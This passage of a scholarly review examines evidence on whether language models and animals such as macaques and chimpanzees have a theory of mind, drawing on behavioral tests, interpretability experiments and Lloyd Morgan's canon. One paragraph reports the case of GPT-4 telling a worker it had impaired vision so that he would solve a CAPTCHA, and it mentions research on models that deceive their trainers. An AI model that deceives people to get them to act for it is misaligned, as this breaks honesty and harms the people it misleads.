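The failures varied. GPT-4 still got 83.3 percent right when someone told the character about the move. Most of the models also did well on stories about labeled containers when the label was accurate, so they were not simply naming whatever the container did not hold.

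Shapira and colleagues suggested two reasons for the failures besides a lack of theory of mind. People seldom write about someone who looks for a thing and sees it straight away, so a model learns to expect surprises. Companies also train newer models to be helpful, which may lead a model to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that nobody needs. If so, the models may have completed the wrong kind of story.

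Lurz's distinction between minimal and complementary rivals helps to interpret these results. A model using a text regularity based on exactly the same cues as a mind-reader would have taken transparency into account, and so would also have succeeded with the transparent bag. The failures are therefore evidence against both mind-reading and that kind of regularity. They are better explained by a narrower pattern that fits the famous stories and little else.

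### Not knowing about beliefs, or not knowing about bags

A model could also fail because it knows too little about transparent plastic. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen tested this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) by changing the transparent-container story a little at a time. They concluded that models often fail because they miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out such inferences.

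Bloom and German defended three-year-olds in the same way, arguing that they may fail a false-belief task for reasons unrelated to belief. The defense is fair, but the improvement is ambiguous. An added sentence that comes closer to stating what Sam knows leaves a model less to infer about her mind and makes the answer easier to reach from the words alone. The defense also does not cover every failure. Realizing that Mark, who put the cat in the box, thinks it is in the box requires no knowledge of transparency.

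Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, cite an experiment in which the alterations lowered people's scores too, though models did significantly worse than people. They also note that putting a scene into words changes it. A child watching a puppet show can ignore the label, but a reader expects the writer to have mentioned it for a reason. Researchers should therefore test an alteration on people before calling it trivial.

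### What language statistics predict

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared a model with people on 192 new passages. In half of them, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves, and Anna moves it to a basket while he is away. In the other half, he watches her move it. Every passage mentions the box and the basket twice each, and the researchers varied which was mentioned first and which last, so a model could not succeed by always repeating the first or last place mentioned.

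GPT-3 gave the correct place the higher probability in 74.5 percent of passages, while people were right 82.7 percent of the time. GPT-3's probabilities predicted which place each person would name much better when combined with whether Sean had seen the move, so people were using information about Sean's knowledge that the probabilities did not capture.

People's lead over GPT-3 depends on which participants one counts. The researchers excluded 513 of 1,156 participants for failing simple questions about where the object had been. Before the exclusions, participants who named one of the two places were right only 73.1 percent of the time, slightly less often than GPT-3. Most of the wrong answers to the screening questions named neither place, so the exclusions were reasonable. Still, the experiment shows that people are far from perfect even on a basic false-belief story.

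In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used the same materials to test 41 models whose inner workings are open to researchers. Only 14 reliably distinguished stories in which the character saw the move from those in which he did not. The best model again scored 74.5 percent, and the average was 56.4 percent, not far above guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. None of the models fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers.

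The choice of verb had a smaller effect. Both people and models were more likely to name the old place after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". Writers often use "thinks" when the thought is wrong, and a model can learn this from the contexts in which the word appears. The size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Language statistics could therefore explain why people respond to "thinks" as they do, but the statistics learned by these models could not explain how much people respond to what John saw.

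These experiments test how much a system can learn from text, but they don't identify what it has learned. If representing beliefs helps to predict the next word, training on text alone might produce a system that represents them. That system's success would come from language statistics but would not support the text-regularity explanation. Failure is also hard to generalize from, because the 2026 sample left out the strongest commercial models. Even a perfect score would not show that children learn this way, because GPT-3's training text contained more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard.

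### Matching answers and matching computation

Much of the disagreement about these scores comes from an ambiguity that Hu and colleagues try to remove. Asking whether a model has a theory of mind can mean asking whether it gives the same answers as people (behavior-matching) or whether it reaches them by the same kind of process (computation-matching). A person who sees an action *A* and infers a mental state *M* does so by some computation, and a model may get from *A* to *M* by a quite different one. A still more specific claim is that the shared computation is a theory, a model of how mental states cause actions that one can run backward to infer the mental states.

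Their example is the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognizes itself. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would have to conclude that it recognizes itself or that the test is useless for animals. In the same way, Kosinski's dilemma leaves out the possibility that a test measures theory of mind in children and something else in language models. Trott and colleagues call this view differential construct validity.

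This view is sensible, but it needs support from outside the test. We have good reason to think that no child has a lookup table of false-belief stories. The engineer knows exactly how the robot works, but nobody yet knows exactly how a large language model works. To apply the example to a model, a skeptic must show that the model is like the robot in the relevant way. Ullman tried to show this from behavior alone, by altering the stories.

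It gets harder over time to tell how a model reaches its answers. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which a company keeps updating a model with the questions it failed. The model's scores rise but its method stays the same, like a lookup table that gains an entry after each mistake. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included questions from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. Hu and colleagues recommend open models that stay fixed. This lets researchers check what a model has learned from, but it rules out many of the most capable models.

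### Two worlds with the same logic

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tried to test the computation behind GPT-4o's answers instead of the answers themselves. They define a theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behavior. A system that has one should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, apply the same model to situations that differ only on the surface, and use it both to predict actions and to infer the mental states behind them. The model doesn't have to be humanlike or even accurate, as long as the system uses the same one throughout.

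In the first of their two worlds, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o received a description of the real contents, what Jason believes is in each container, and which fruits he likes. It then gave the probability that he would open each container. There are nine combinations of beliefs, nine of contents and three of likes and dislikes, since Jason always likes at least one fruit. This makes 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 prompts.

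Jason should cross the room to the basket only if he believes that it has something he likes and that the nearer box doesn't. That happens in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so "box" is the right answer about 85 percent of the time. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with those of several simple programs. One combined beliefs, desires and costs, while the others left out at least one of these. GPT-4o agreed most with the complete program and less with the one that always chose the box, so it was doing more than picking the nearer container.

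The second world is a film festival whose language the character does not speak. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each may be an action film, a romance or both. Every situation with fruit has an exact counterpart with films. GPT-4o again agreed most with the complete program, though less closely than before. The researchers then measured how well its answers in one world predicted its answers in the other. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

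| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the worlds | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| What he believes | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| What he likes | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| What he believes and likes together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

The last experiment checked whether GPT-4o's predictions and inferences were consistent within each world. If it predicts that someone who likes only apples will open the box, then his opening the box should raise the probability it assigns to that preference by the amount Bayes' rule gives. GPT-4o's inferences did not follow its predictions closely enough to meet the researchers' standard of near-perfect agreement. A more lenient check gave the inferred mental states back to GPT-4o and tested whether it would predict the action it had just explained. Agreement again fell short of the standard.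 The researchers concluded that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences were unrelated, but falling short of near-perfect agreement does not show that.

### Would people reach the ceiling?

Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations at or near 1 from anyone with a theory of mind, but they report none for people, who may not reach that standard. Suppose a man answers correctly 90 percent of the time in each world, and his slips are random. His answers in the two worlds would correlate at only about 0.47, because "box" is right so often that the correlation depends heavily on a few cases. At 95 percent accuracy, the correlation would be about 0.68. GPT-4o's correlation comes from probabilities instead of single choices, so the comparison is rough, but a correlation of 0.48 is clearly compatible with a general understanding applied with occasional slips.

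The low figure for desires has another possible explanation. If Jason opens the nearby box believing that it contains both fruits, he might like apples, oranges or both. Anyone guessing which has to rely on what people usually like. Most people like both apples and oranges, but plenty of people who enjoy action films avoid romances, so a perfect mind-reader could give different answers in the two worlds.

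The high figure for beliefs may be less impressive than it looks, because the prompts stated what was really in the containers or showing at the festival. A model could give matching answers in both worlds by assuming that the character believed whatever was true, the mistake three-year-olds make about Sally. The correlation alone cannot show whether GPT-4o did this. It would help to have a human comparison group and prompts that leave out the real contents.

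The design makes progress on the logical problem. A collection of separate patterns about fruit, walking and film schedules predicts poor agreement between the worlds, whereas a single general model predicts good agreement. The experiment can therefore favor one hypothesis over the other, much as Sober hoped to do by giving chimpanzees two tasks in quick succession. But a high correlation would not have shown that the general model was about minds. The prompts state the character's beliefs and desires in words, and a system could follow the abstract rule that a character takes the easier option unless the text links only the other one to something he "likes". It could apply that rule in both worlds without representing what liking is. As with Whiten's intervening variable, success would be evidence of one state in place of many links, but what that state represents would still be in dispute.

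### An argument from causation

Tiehen reaches a similar conclusion about language models without relying on a test. He starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn what causes what from statistical associations alone. For example, church records from Murcia, Spain, show that between 1600 and 1836 rain was 71 percent more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. This could be because prayer brings rain or, more plausibly, because droughts lead people to pray and, in that region, tend to end in rain. Choosing between these explanations requires either prior causal assumptions or the chance to intervene, for instance by praying at random.

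Tiehen argues that language models cannot understand causation because they learn only associations between words and have no causal assumptions built in. He concludes that they cannot have a theory of mind, since a theory of mind is a theory of what mental states cause. He attributes their good scores instead to the associations they learn among words for mental states.

The weakest step is the claim that text provides only associations. A model's training text includes reports of experiments and people's explanations of why prayer and rain go together in Murcia. These record other people's interventions and causal reasoning, so a system may well be able to learn something about causes from them. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial and largely takes it as a premise. He also assumes that people understand minds by using a theory, and sets aside the view that they do it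 by simulation.

To support his explanation, Tiehen argues that a system that understood minds would use that understanding all the time, pleading, threatening and lying to get what it wants. He finds little evidence that models do this. In one well-known case, GPT-4 told a worker that it had impaired vision so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out machines. Tiehen doubts that GPT-4 acted as independently as news reports implied. But he grants that regular deception in pursuit of a goal would be much better evidence of understanding minds than any test score, and that research on models that seem to deceive their trainers is relevant.

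Ape researchers once distrusted field reports of deception because an animal could have learned each trick without understanding minds. A language model has even more examples of lies to learn from, so scheming would not be strong evidence that it understands minds. The absence of scheming would not be strong evidence against such understanding either, since a system might understand minds perfectly well and have no goal that manipulation would serve.

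### Newer models

Trott and colleagues recommend testing language models with the kind of varied experiments that Halina defends for apes. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *CogToM*, which has 8,513 questions across 46 kinds of task. They tested 22 models, which had to choose one of four answers without writing out their reasoning first. The best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max from 2025, scored above 80 percent overall. Scores on the older types of question clustered between 90 and 100 percent, so those tests can no longer distinguish the best models.

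Questions about what another person perceives were far harder. The median score was about 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in chimpanzees, which do best when a task depends on what a rival can see and usually fail when they must choose a container according to a false belief. Chimpanzees get constant practice with lines of sight, while language models learn from text, which often discusses beliefs. The difference suggests that neither apes nor these models have a human-like understanding of minds that works equally well for seeing and believing. It also supports Pi and colleagues' view that some failures begin with poor knowledge of the physical scene. These results call for some caution because GPT-5.1 drafted many of the questions, although people checked them all.

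*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games instead of stories. In one, the player was an employee who decided in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, and most of the other models earned less. GPT-4.1 caught up with people when the prompt made it predict the employer's choice before making its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adapted better than people did.

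A game avoids some of the problems with stories, because there is no published answer for what this opponent will do next. The researchers also compared mathematical models of how players choose. The simplest learns which of its own moves succeed, another estimates the opponent's next move, and a third also estimates how its own moves will influence the opponent. The third model fitted people's choices best. But all these estimates come from past moves, and a behavior-reader could make them without supposing that the opponent has a mind. The opponent in this experiment was a program, so playing well required only accurate predictions of its behavior.

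| Test | Models | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trott and colleagues, first study | GPT-3 | 2022 | 74.5% correct, people 82.7% |
| Ullman | GPT-3.5 | Early 2023 | Wrong about belief in all eight altered stories |
| Shapira and colleagues | GPT-4 | 2023 | 97.5% on original stories, 0% with transparent containers |
| Kosinski | GPT-4 | June 2023 | 75% of tasks solved |
| Muchovej and colleagues | GPT-4o | November 2024 | Action predictions correlate at 0.48 |
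| Sohail and colleagues | GPT-5 and others | August to October 2025 | GPT-5 level with people in one game, ahead in the other |
| Tong and colleagues | 22 models, up to GPT-5.1 | Published January 2026 | Best above 80%, median on perception about 20% |
| Trott and colleagues, second study | 41 open models | Published February 2026 | Best 74.5% correct |

The most striking failures in the table come from the oldest models, and they are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. None of these studies reran the transparent bag or the paired worlds on a model released in 2026. Muchovej and colleagues tested only GPT-4o; they expected other models to do similarly but did not check. Rerunning the paired worlds would be worthwhile, especially with people as a comparison. The transparent bag would be a less informative test, because a newer model may have learned the right answer from the many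 papers that discuss it. Ullman foresaw this problem in 2023 and wrote in a footnote that researchers would have to think of new stories.

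## Evidence from inside language models

The logical problem applies to tests that show only what an animal or a program does. With an openly published language model, researchers can also read every number the program computes on its way to an answer, and change those numbers to see what happens.

A language model converts each word of a story into a long list of numbers and revises the lists in a series of layers. In every layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. The list at the last word of the prompt determines the model's next word. If the model represents what a character believes, that representation must be in these lists.

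### Reading a belief from the numbers

In probing, a researcher trains a simple classifier to recover some fact, such as a character's belief, from a model's internal numbers. Suppose an attention head produces only two numbers, which are close to 3 and 1 when a character thinks a jug holds oat milk and close to 1 and 3 when she thinks it holds almond milk. Subtracting the second from the first gives about 2 or −2, so the sign indicates her belief. A real probe multiplies each of many numbers by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The researcher sets the weights using some stories and tests them on others.

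Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The model received the story followed by a statement about what the pitcher contains. One probe was trained to predict whether the statement was true, and another whether Noor believed it.

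| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True, and Noor thinks so | False, and Noor thinks it false |
| Noor misses the swap | True, but Noor thinks it false | False, but Noor thinks it true |

The probe could predict from many attention heads whether the statement was actually true. Its predictions of whether Noor believed the statement were no better than chance for most heads, but were more than 80 percent accurate for a group in the middle layers.

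Whether Noor agrees with a statement depends on the combination of whether she saw the swap and whether the statement is true. A probe that could only add up separate signals for those two facts would get at most three of the four cases right, or 75 percent if all four are equally common. Probes on the best heads scored higher than that, so those heads had probably combined the two facts already. The margin is small, though, and if you try a probe on every head in a model, some will score well partly by luck. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes similar success with a model that processes video, using scenes in a simple grid world.

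A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. Removing that information may therefore leave the model's behavior unchanged.

### Changing the numbers

In a causal intervention, the researcher alters a model's internal activity and checks whether its answer changes as predicted. Zhu and colleagues shifted the activity of the heads on which their probes did best in a chosen direction while the model answered questions about what characters believed, and compared the results with shifts in random directions. Each story had one version in which the character knew about the change and one in which she was mistaken. They also tested DeepSeek-7B, another small model.

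| Model | Direction of the push | Right when she knows | Right when she is mistaken | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral | Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral | "True for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral | "True for the character, false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek | None | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek | Random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
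| DeepSeek | "True for the character, false in fact" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Pushing Mistral toward "true for the character" had no useful effect, although a probe could decode this information from the same heads. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the facts overwhelmed it. Pushing along the combined direction did change the answers. But when a character is mistaken, the right answer is always true for her and false in fact, so the push could help just by making the model favor answers that contradict the facts.

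The last column checks this, because the two versions of a story need opposite answers and a fixed preference can't get both right. Mistral's score nearly doubled, so it must have been using what the character saw. The push may only have weakened a bias toward the facts, which had been hiding this. DeepSeek's score barely moved, so it is unclear whether it became better at telling the two versions apart.

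Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction they had found with belief questions to questions about what the character would do next. Mistral's share of pairs answered correctly rose from 26 to 33 percent, while a push in a random direction left it at 26. The effect is modest, but it would be expected if one internal state helps with more than one kind of question.

### How a model keeps track of who saw what

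Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used a more precise method than pushing a model's activity in one direction. They copied the model's activity from one story into its processing of another. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model answers "coffee".

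The researchers also ran the model on a second story in which Carla comes first and the drinks are new, so that the answer is "tea". They then copied the numbers at the last word of the second prompt into the same place in the first. If those numbers already contain the answer, the model should output "tea". If they instead contain a reference, such as "the first drink in the story", the model should output "beer", which is the first drink in Bob and Carla's original story but the wrong answer to both stories.

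Copying the numbers from layers 34 to 52 made the model output "beer", and copying them after layer 56 made it output "tea" in all 80 test cases. The model seems to label each character, container and drink by its order of appearance and to store these labels together. To answer a question, it finds the label of the right drink and uses it to fetch the word. Prakash and colleagues call this kind of retrieval a lookback.

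They then added sentences about who could see whom. If Bob cannot see what Carla does, the right answer to the question of what he believes her container holds is "unknown". When they replaced the model's internal representation of the sentence about visibility with one from a story in which Bob can see Carla, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. In layers 10 to 23, it was enough to replace the representation at that sentence, and after layer 31, the one at the question. In the layers between, they had to replace both. This makes sense if the sentence and the question hold matching halves of a reference, so that changing only one breaks the match. They could not determine exactly what the model retrieves in this step, but their evidence suggests that it is the label of the character being watched.

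These results are hard to explain by a narrow regularity in the text, because nobody would have predicted "beer" from one. But the mechanism does not obviously involve belief. Looking up the drink that goes with Carla and her container would answer "What did Carla pour?" just as well. In these stories, a character who misses something has no belief about it rather than a false one, so the visibility step could just record who had access to what. The 80 cases were also limited to ones the model already got right, although the researchers found the same mechanism in the collection that Noor's story comes from.

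### One place for the answer, another for whose answer it is

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for how language models distinguish a belief from a fact. Their basic text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Models with about seven billion parameters or more can say both what Anna thinks and what is true. The researchers searched for a small part of a model's internal activity that, when copied from another example, changes the model's answer to that example's color.

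The part of the model trained to control answers about what Anna thinks was not specific to belief. It also controlled answers about the real color, with 87 to 95 percent of its usual effect, in models from three families. A probe could perfectly distinguish believed colors from real ones using the activity at the color words, but the part that supplied the color did not use this information to select between them.

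The selection between reality and Anna's belief happened at the end of the question. A model usually completes "The cup is" with "red". The researchers took a small component from an unrelated text about someone's belief regarding a different color and inserted it at that point. The model then produced "blue" every time, never the color from the other text. The component worked like a switch that selects Anna's version of events, and a separate component selected reality. Removing the belief component from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96 percent to zero, while removing a random component of the same size made almost no difference.

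In some texts, the model had to infer Anna's belief from which of two painters she had seen. Changing which painter she saw changed the model's answer about 99 percent of the time. The part of the model's activity that held the color was largely the same as when the text stated the belief directly. In untuned models, a part trained on one kind of text kept 74 to 97 percent of its effect on the other. This counts against the idea that the part only records who was present at an event.

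A skeptic could still say that the switch means something like "according to Anna", much as we say "according to the map" or "according to the novel". The evidence so far favors this reading. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same arrangement handles fiction, hypothetical situations and other times. They also note that the questions in their texts are only about what someone thinks, never about what she will do.

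*Mechanist* (2026) identified attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small model, that matter for answering from a stated belief instead of a known fact. Disabling them had a larger effect as training progressed and the model got better at answering this way.

### Shared machinery for minds and for conversation

If models have a general understanding of minds, it should also help them understand speakers, because people often mean more than they literally say. Linguists call working out this extra meaning pragmatic reasoning. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether understanding minds and pragmatic reasoning rely on the same parts of a model. Across 48 models, scores on the two kinds of task were moderately correlated (0.68), but they would also be correlated if some models were better than others at everything.

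The researchers therefore borrowed a method from brain imaging. They compared a model's activity on stories about false beliefs with its activity on stories about false records, such as an out-of-date printed bus schedule. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep an outdated version of the facts apart from the current one, but only the first involves a mind. They also used three other sets of stories, about economic games, moral responsibility and what speakers intend. They then picked the units that responded most differently, up to 1 percent of the total, and set them to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units that showed no such difference. They repeated this in 20 models.

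Disabling the selected units lowered scores on both theory-of-mind and pragmatic tasks, but only slightly more than the control did. On the scale of the statistical analysis, the drops were 0.25 and 0.30, only 0.06 and 0.07 more than the control's. The researchers had also predicted that pragmatic reasoning would decline more than basic language ability. The estimate was in that direction, but its interval included zero (−0.07 to 0.41).

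Two further results suggest that the units are less specific to minds. Only three of the eight ways of selecting units beat the control, clearly or marginally. Selecting them with stories about speakers' intentions did not, though those stories should have been the closest to pragmatic reasoning. Disabling units selected with the belief and game stories also hurt entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are as they move in a text, about as much as it hurt the other two abilities. Tsvilodub and colleagues accept that all three abilities may share machinery for entity tracking, which would fit the labels that Prakash's team found. An earlier attempt by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, with far fewer stories, had found no strong evidence of theory-of-mind units.

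### Where the mechanisms give out

A mechanism that works for Bob and Carla may fail on other stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that models' representations of the facts are fairly stable, but their representations of others' beliefs change with the prompt's wording, even when the wording should not matter. The same work found that these representations become more reliable in larger models.

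Tests of nested beliefs show a different limit. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses stories with questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" A different event settles each layer of belief, so a model cannot answer by finding one event that everybody saw. The researchers then blocked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B from using the stories' paragraphs, one paragraph at a time.

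When a model answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the event that settled the whole question made its answer over 100,000 times less probable. Hiding the paragraphs for the intermediate layers mattered much less. On four-layer questions, 75 percent of Gemma's errors and half of Qwen's were correct answers to a simpler question, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. In these cases, hiding the paragraph that settled the simpler question usually had the largest effect, so the models had relied on evidence about the wrong person's view.

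Information about each character also reached the end of the prompt from that character's name without passing through the other names, so the models do not seem to work out step by step what Amy thinks Ben thinks. But failing at this is poor evidence that a system lacks a theory of mind, because in a small pilot, people who could not reread the stories got only 6.7 percent of the four-layer questions right.

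A model that uses an unfamiliar method may still have the ability. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that a program can add even if it uses a method no human uses, provided the method works for new numbers. By that standard, a model that numbers the characters in a story should be judged by how many kinds of story its method can handle, even though children probably don't use that method.

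Millière and Rathkopf also describe small networks that learned a general method for arithmetic but kept making errors because memorized answers interfered with it. Similar interference could explain the errors on the transparent-bag story. A model that says Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate might still represent, in its middle layers, that she sees popcorn. Researchers could check by probing models on stories they get wrong, and then weakening whatever favors the answer to the well-known version.

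### Telling "was there" from "believes"

Suppose researchers find a state inside a model that controls its answer about where Sally will look for her chocolate. That state could represent at least three things: whether Sally was present when the chocolate moved, some source's version of where the chocolate is, or where Sally believes it is. All three would produce the same answers to the standard story. To tell them apart, researchers could find the state using stories about what people saw, then alter it in other stories.

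| Story in which the experimenter alters the state | "Was present" | "Some source's version" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally learns of the move by telephone | No change | Sally's expected search changes | Sally's expected search changes |
| An old photograph shows the chocolate in the basket | No change | Answer about the photograph changes | No change |
| Sally wants to avoid the thing that moved | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | She avoids the place where she would otherwise have searched |

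The third test matters because the same belief can lead to different behavior. Sally should go to the basket if it holds chocolate and stay away if it holds a spider. A state that only supplies the word "basket" would not produce this reversal.

Steele and colleagues ran something like the first test. They compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model must infer from what a character sees, and the result counts against "was present". Their companion paper suggests that at least part of the mechanism would fail the second test. A model could also have a separate state specific to beliefs, and the units that Tsvilodub and colleagues selected with the false-belief stories are reasonable candidates. The next step would be to disable those units and check whether the model can still answer questions about photographs and old schedules. Little work has been done on the third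 test, and the closest result is Zhu's modest transfer from belief to action.

Finding a state that passed all three would settle much of what behavior alone leaves open. Researchers would know that the model has an intervening variable without having to infer one from its choices. A skeptic could still say that the state represents what Sally's evidence supports and deny that it represents her belief. But if the state responds to every kind of evidence and combines with desires as beliefs do, Buckner's answer to the semantic problem leaves the two sides little to disagree about.

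### Silencing part of a monkey's brain

The closest experiment on animals is much coarser. In *Macaques Exhibit Implicit Gaze Bias Anticipating Others’ False-Belief-Driven Actions* (2020), Hayashi, Akikawa and colleagues showed eight Japanese macaques films modeled on the ones made for apes. In a typical film, an object is moved from one box to another while a man is away, then removed before he returns. The monkeys more often looked first at the box where he wrongly believed the object was (P = 0.0013). This result was unexpected because earlier looking-time studies had found no sign that macaques attribute false beliefs, according to the review *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex*.

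The researchers then used a virus to give an artificial receptor to neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of five monkeys. This region, at the front of the brain, is active when people think about others' beliefs. A drug that acts on the receptor temporarily quiets those neurons.

| Receptor | Injection | Bias toward the box the man believed in |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Drug | Not detectable (P = 0.45) |
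| No | Drug | Present (P = 0.0025) |
| Yes | Salt water | Present (P = 0.0016) |

With the neurons quieted, the monkeys could still follow moving objects and keep track of hidden ones, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

A bias that is significant in one condition and not in another may still be about equally strong in both. When Hayashi and colleagues compared the conditions directly, the evidence for a difference was weak. Four monkeys received the drug both with and without the receptor, and their first looks differed between the two conditions (P = 0.036). When the researchers pooled all the controls, the difference in first looks narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051). The time spent looking at each box did not differ significantly in either comparison.

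The films also make the drug's effect hard to interpret, because every drug session used the version in which the man doesn't see the object being moved. In that version, the box he thinks holds the object is also the first hiding place, so the drug may have removed a preference for that place. Only two monkeys saw the version that separates this preference from tracking the man's belief, and neither ever received the receptor. Their first looks favored the correct box by a barely significant margin (P = 0.049), but their looking times did not favor it significantly (P = 0.79).

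Even a stronger result would show only that the region helps determine where the monkeys look, much as disabling units in a language model shows that they contribute to its answers. The neurons could be helping the monkey represent a belief or apply the rule that agents search where they last saw something. To do what Prakash's team did, an experimenter would have to record neural activity in a monkey that expects a search on the left, impose it on one that expects a search on the right, and predict where the second monkey will look. A drug that quiets a whole patch of cortex cannot impose a specific pattern of activity.

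## Lloyd Morgan's canon as a rule for choosing between explanations

When mind-reading and a behavior rule explain a result equally well, as with Hayashi's macaques, many researchers choose the rule, citing Lloyd Morgan's canon. Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British pioneer of animal psychology, published the canon in 1894. He wrote that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if one that "stands lower in the psychological scale" could explain it.

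Morgan's dog opened a gate by lifting the latch with his head. The dog had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat what worked, as Halina recounts in *Morgan's Canon* (2026), so his behavior could be explained without assuming that he understood latches. Morgan reasoned the same way about George Romanes's claim that dogs had a general idea of "good for eating" apart from any particular food. According to Curry in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* (2023), Morgan replied that a dog need only recognize particular things as good to eat. He allowed that dogs might have the more abstract idea, but he knew of no separate evidence for it.

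Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", though people often take his canon to mean that the simplest explanation is the best one. He thought that crediting an animal with reason was often the simpler explanation, because it treats the animal like a person and leaves out the long history of accidents and practice behind the behavior.

Morgan's canon allows researchers to explain an animal's behavior by a higher faculty if they already have independent evidence that the animal has that faculty. Morgan added this clarification in 1903, and *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology* (Karin-D'Arcy, 2005) quotes it in full. Some instead read the canon as a ban on attributing higher faculties to animals at all.

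### Morgan's argument from evolution

Most philosophers who have examined Morgan's own argument for the canon consider it fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, disagree, although they mainly aim to explain the argument rather than defend it. They find two premises in it: that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage.

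The first premise makes the lower faculty the safer guess, because the higher one cannot be more common. But the higher one could be almost as common. If 50 species have the lower faculty, the premise is true whether 5 or 45 of them also have the higher one. If 45 do, anyone who assumed that one of the 50 had only the lower faculty would usually be wrong.

The second premise helps fill this gap. If the lower faculty already produces everything an animal does, the higher faculty would bring no advantage and so would not have evolved. This is a reason to think the higher faculty is absent, whereas the logical problem is only a reason to suspend judgment.

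The canon is hard to apply because the lower faculty has to account for everything the animal does. An experiment may show that a behavior rule could explain how a subordinate chimpanzee chooses between two bananas, but it gives little evidence about whether mind-reading would help her in other situations. A higher faculty might also help an animal do the same things with less learning, as a single internal state can when it replaces many separate links.

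Skeptics about chimpanzee mind-reading who rely on Morgan's argument can't also hold that behavior rules work equally well in every situation. Humans read minds, and if a new faculty evolves only when it brings an advantage, mind-reading must have given our ancestors an advantage that behavior-reading did not. There must then be situations in which a mind-reader does better or learns faster than a behavior-reader, and researchers should test chimpanzees in those situations.

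### What counts as simpler

Karin-D'Arcy, who worked with Povinelli on the failed replication of the food-competition experiment, thinks that people have treated three different principles as one. William of Occam advised against assuming unnecessary causes. In the nineteenth century, William Hamilton applied this advice to theories about nature and called it the law of parsimony. Morgan's canon is a narrower rule about when to attribute a faculty known from humans to another species. Halina reports that most researchers now treat the canon as a principle of parsimony but disagree about what makes one explanation simpler than another.

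One measure of simplicity is the number of mental processes in the animal, and by this measure a chimpanzee that only reads behavior is simpler than one that also reads minds. Another is the number of evolutionary changes. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued in 1991 that if chimpanzees behave like us, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes cause the behavior, because otherwise evolution must have produced similar behavior in two different ways. Halina gives the example of causal learning. Because chimpanzees are so closely related to humans, we might accept that they have human-like causal learning as well as associative learning, even though this adds a mental process.

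The two measures can be compared by counting both for three accounts of how humans came to read minds:

| Account | Processes in chimpanzees | Evolutionary changes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior-reading and then mind-reading evolved before the human and chimpanzee lines split | 2 | 2 |
| Each line evolved behavior-reading after the split, and humans added mind-reading | 1 | 3 |
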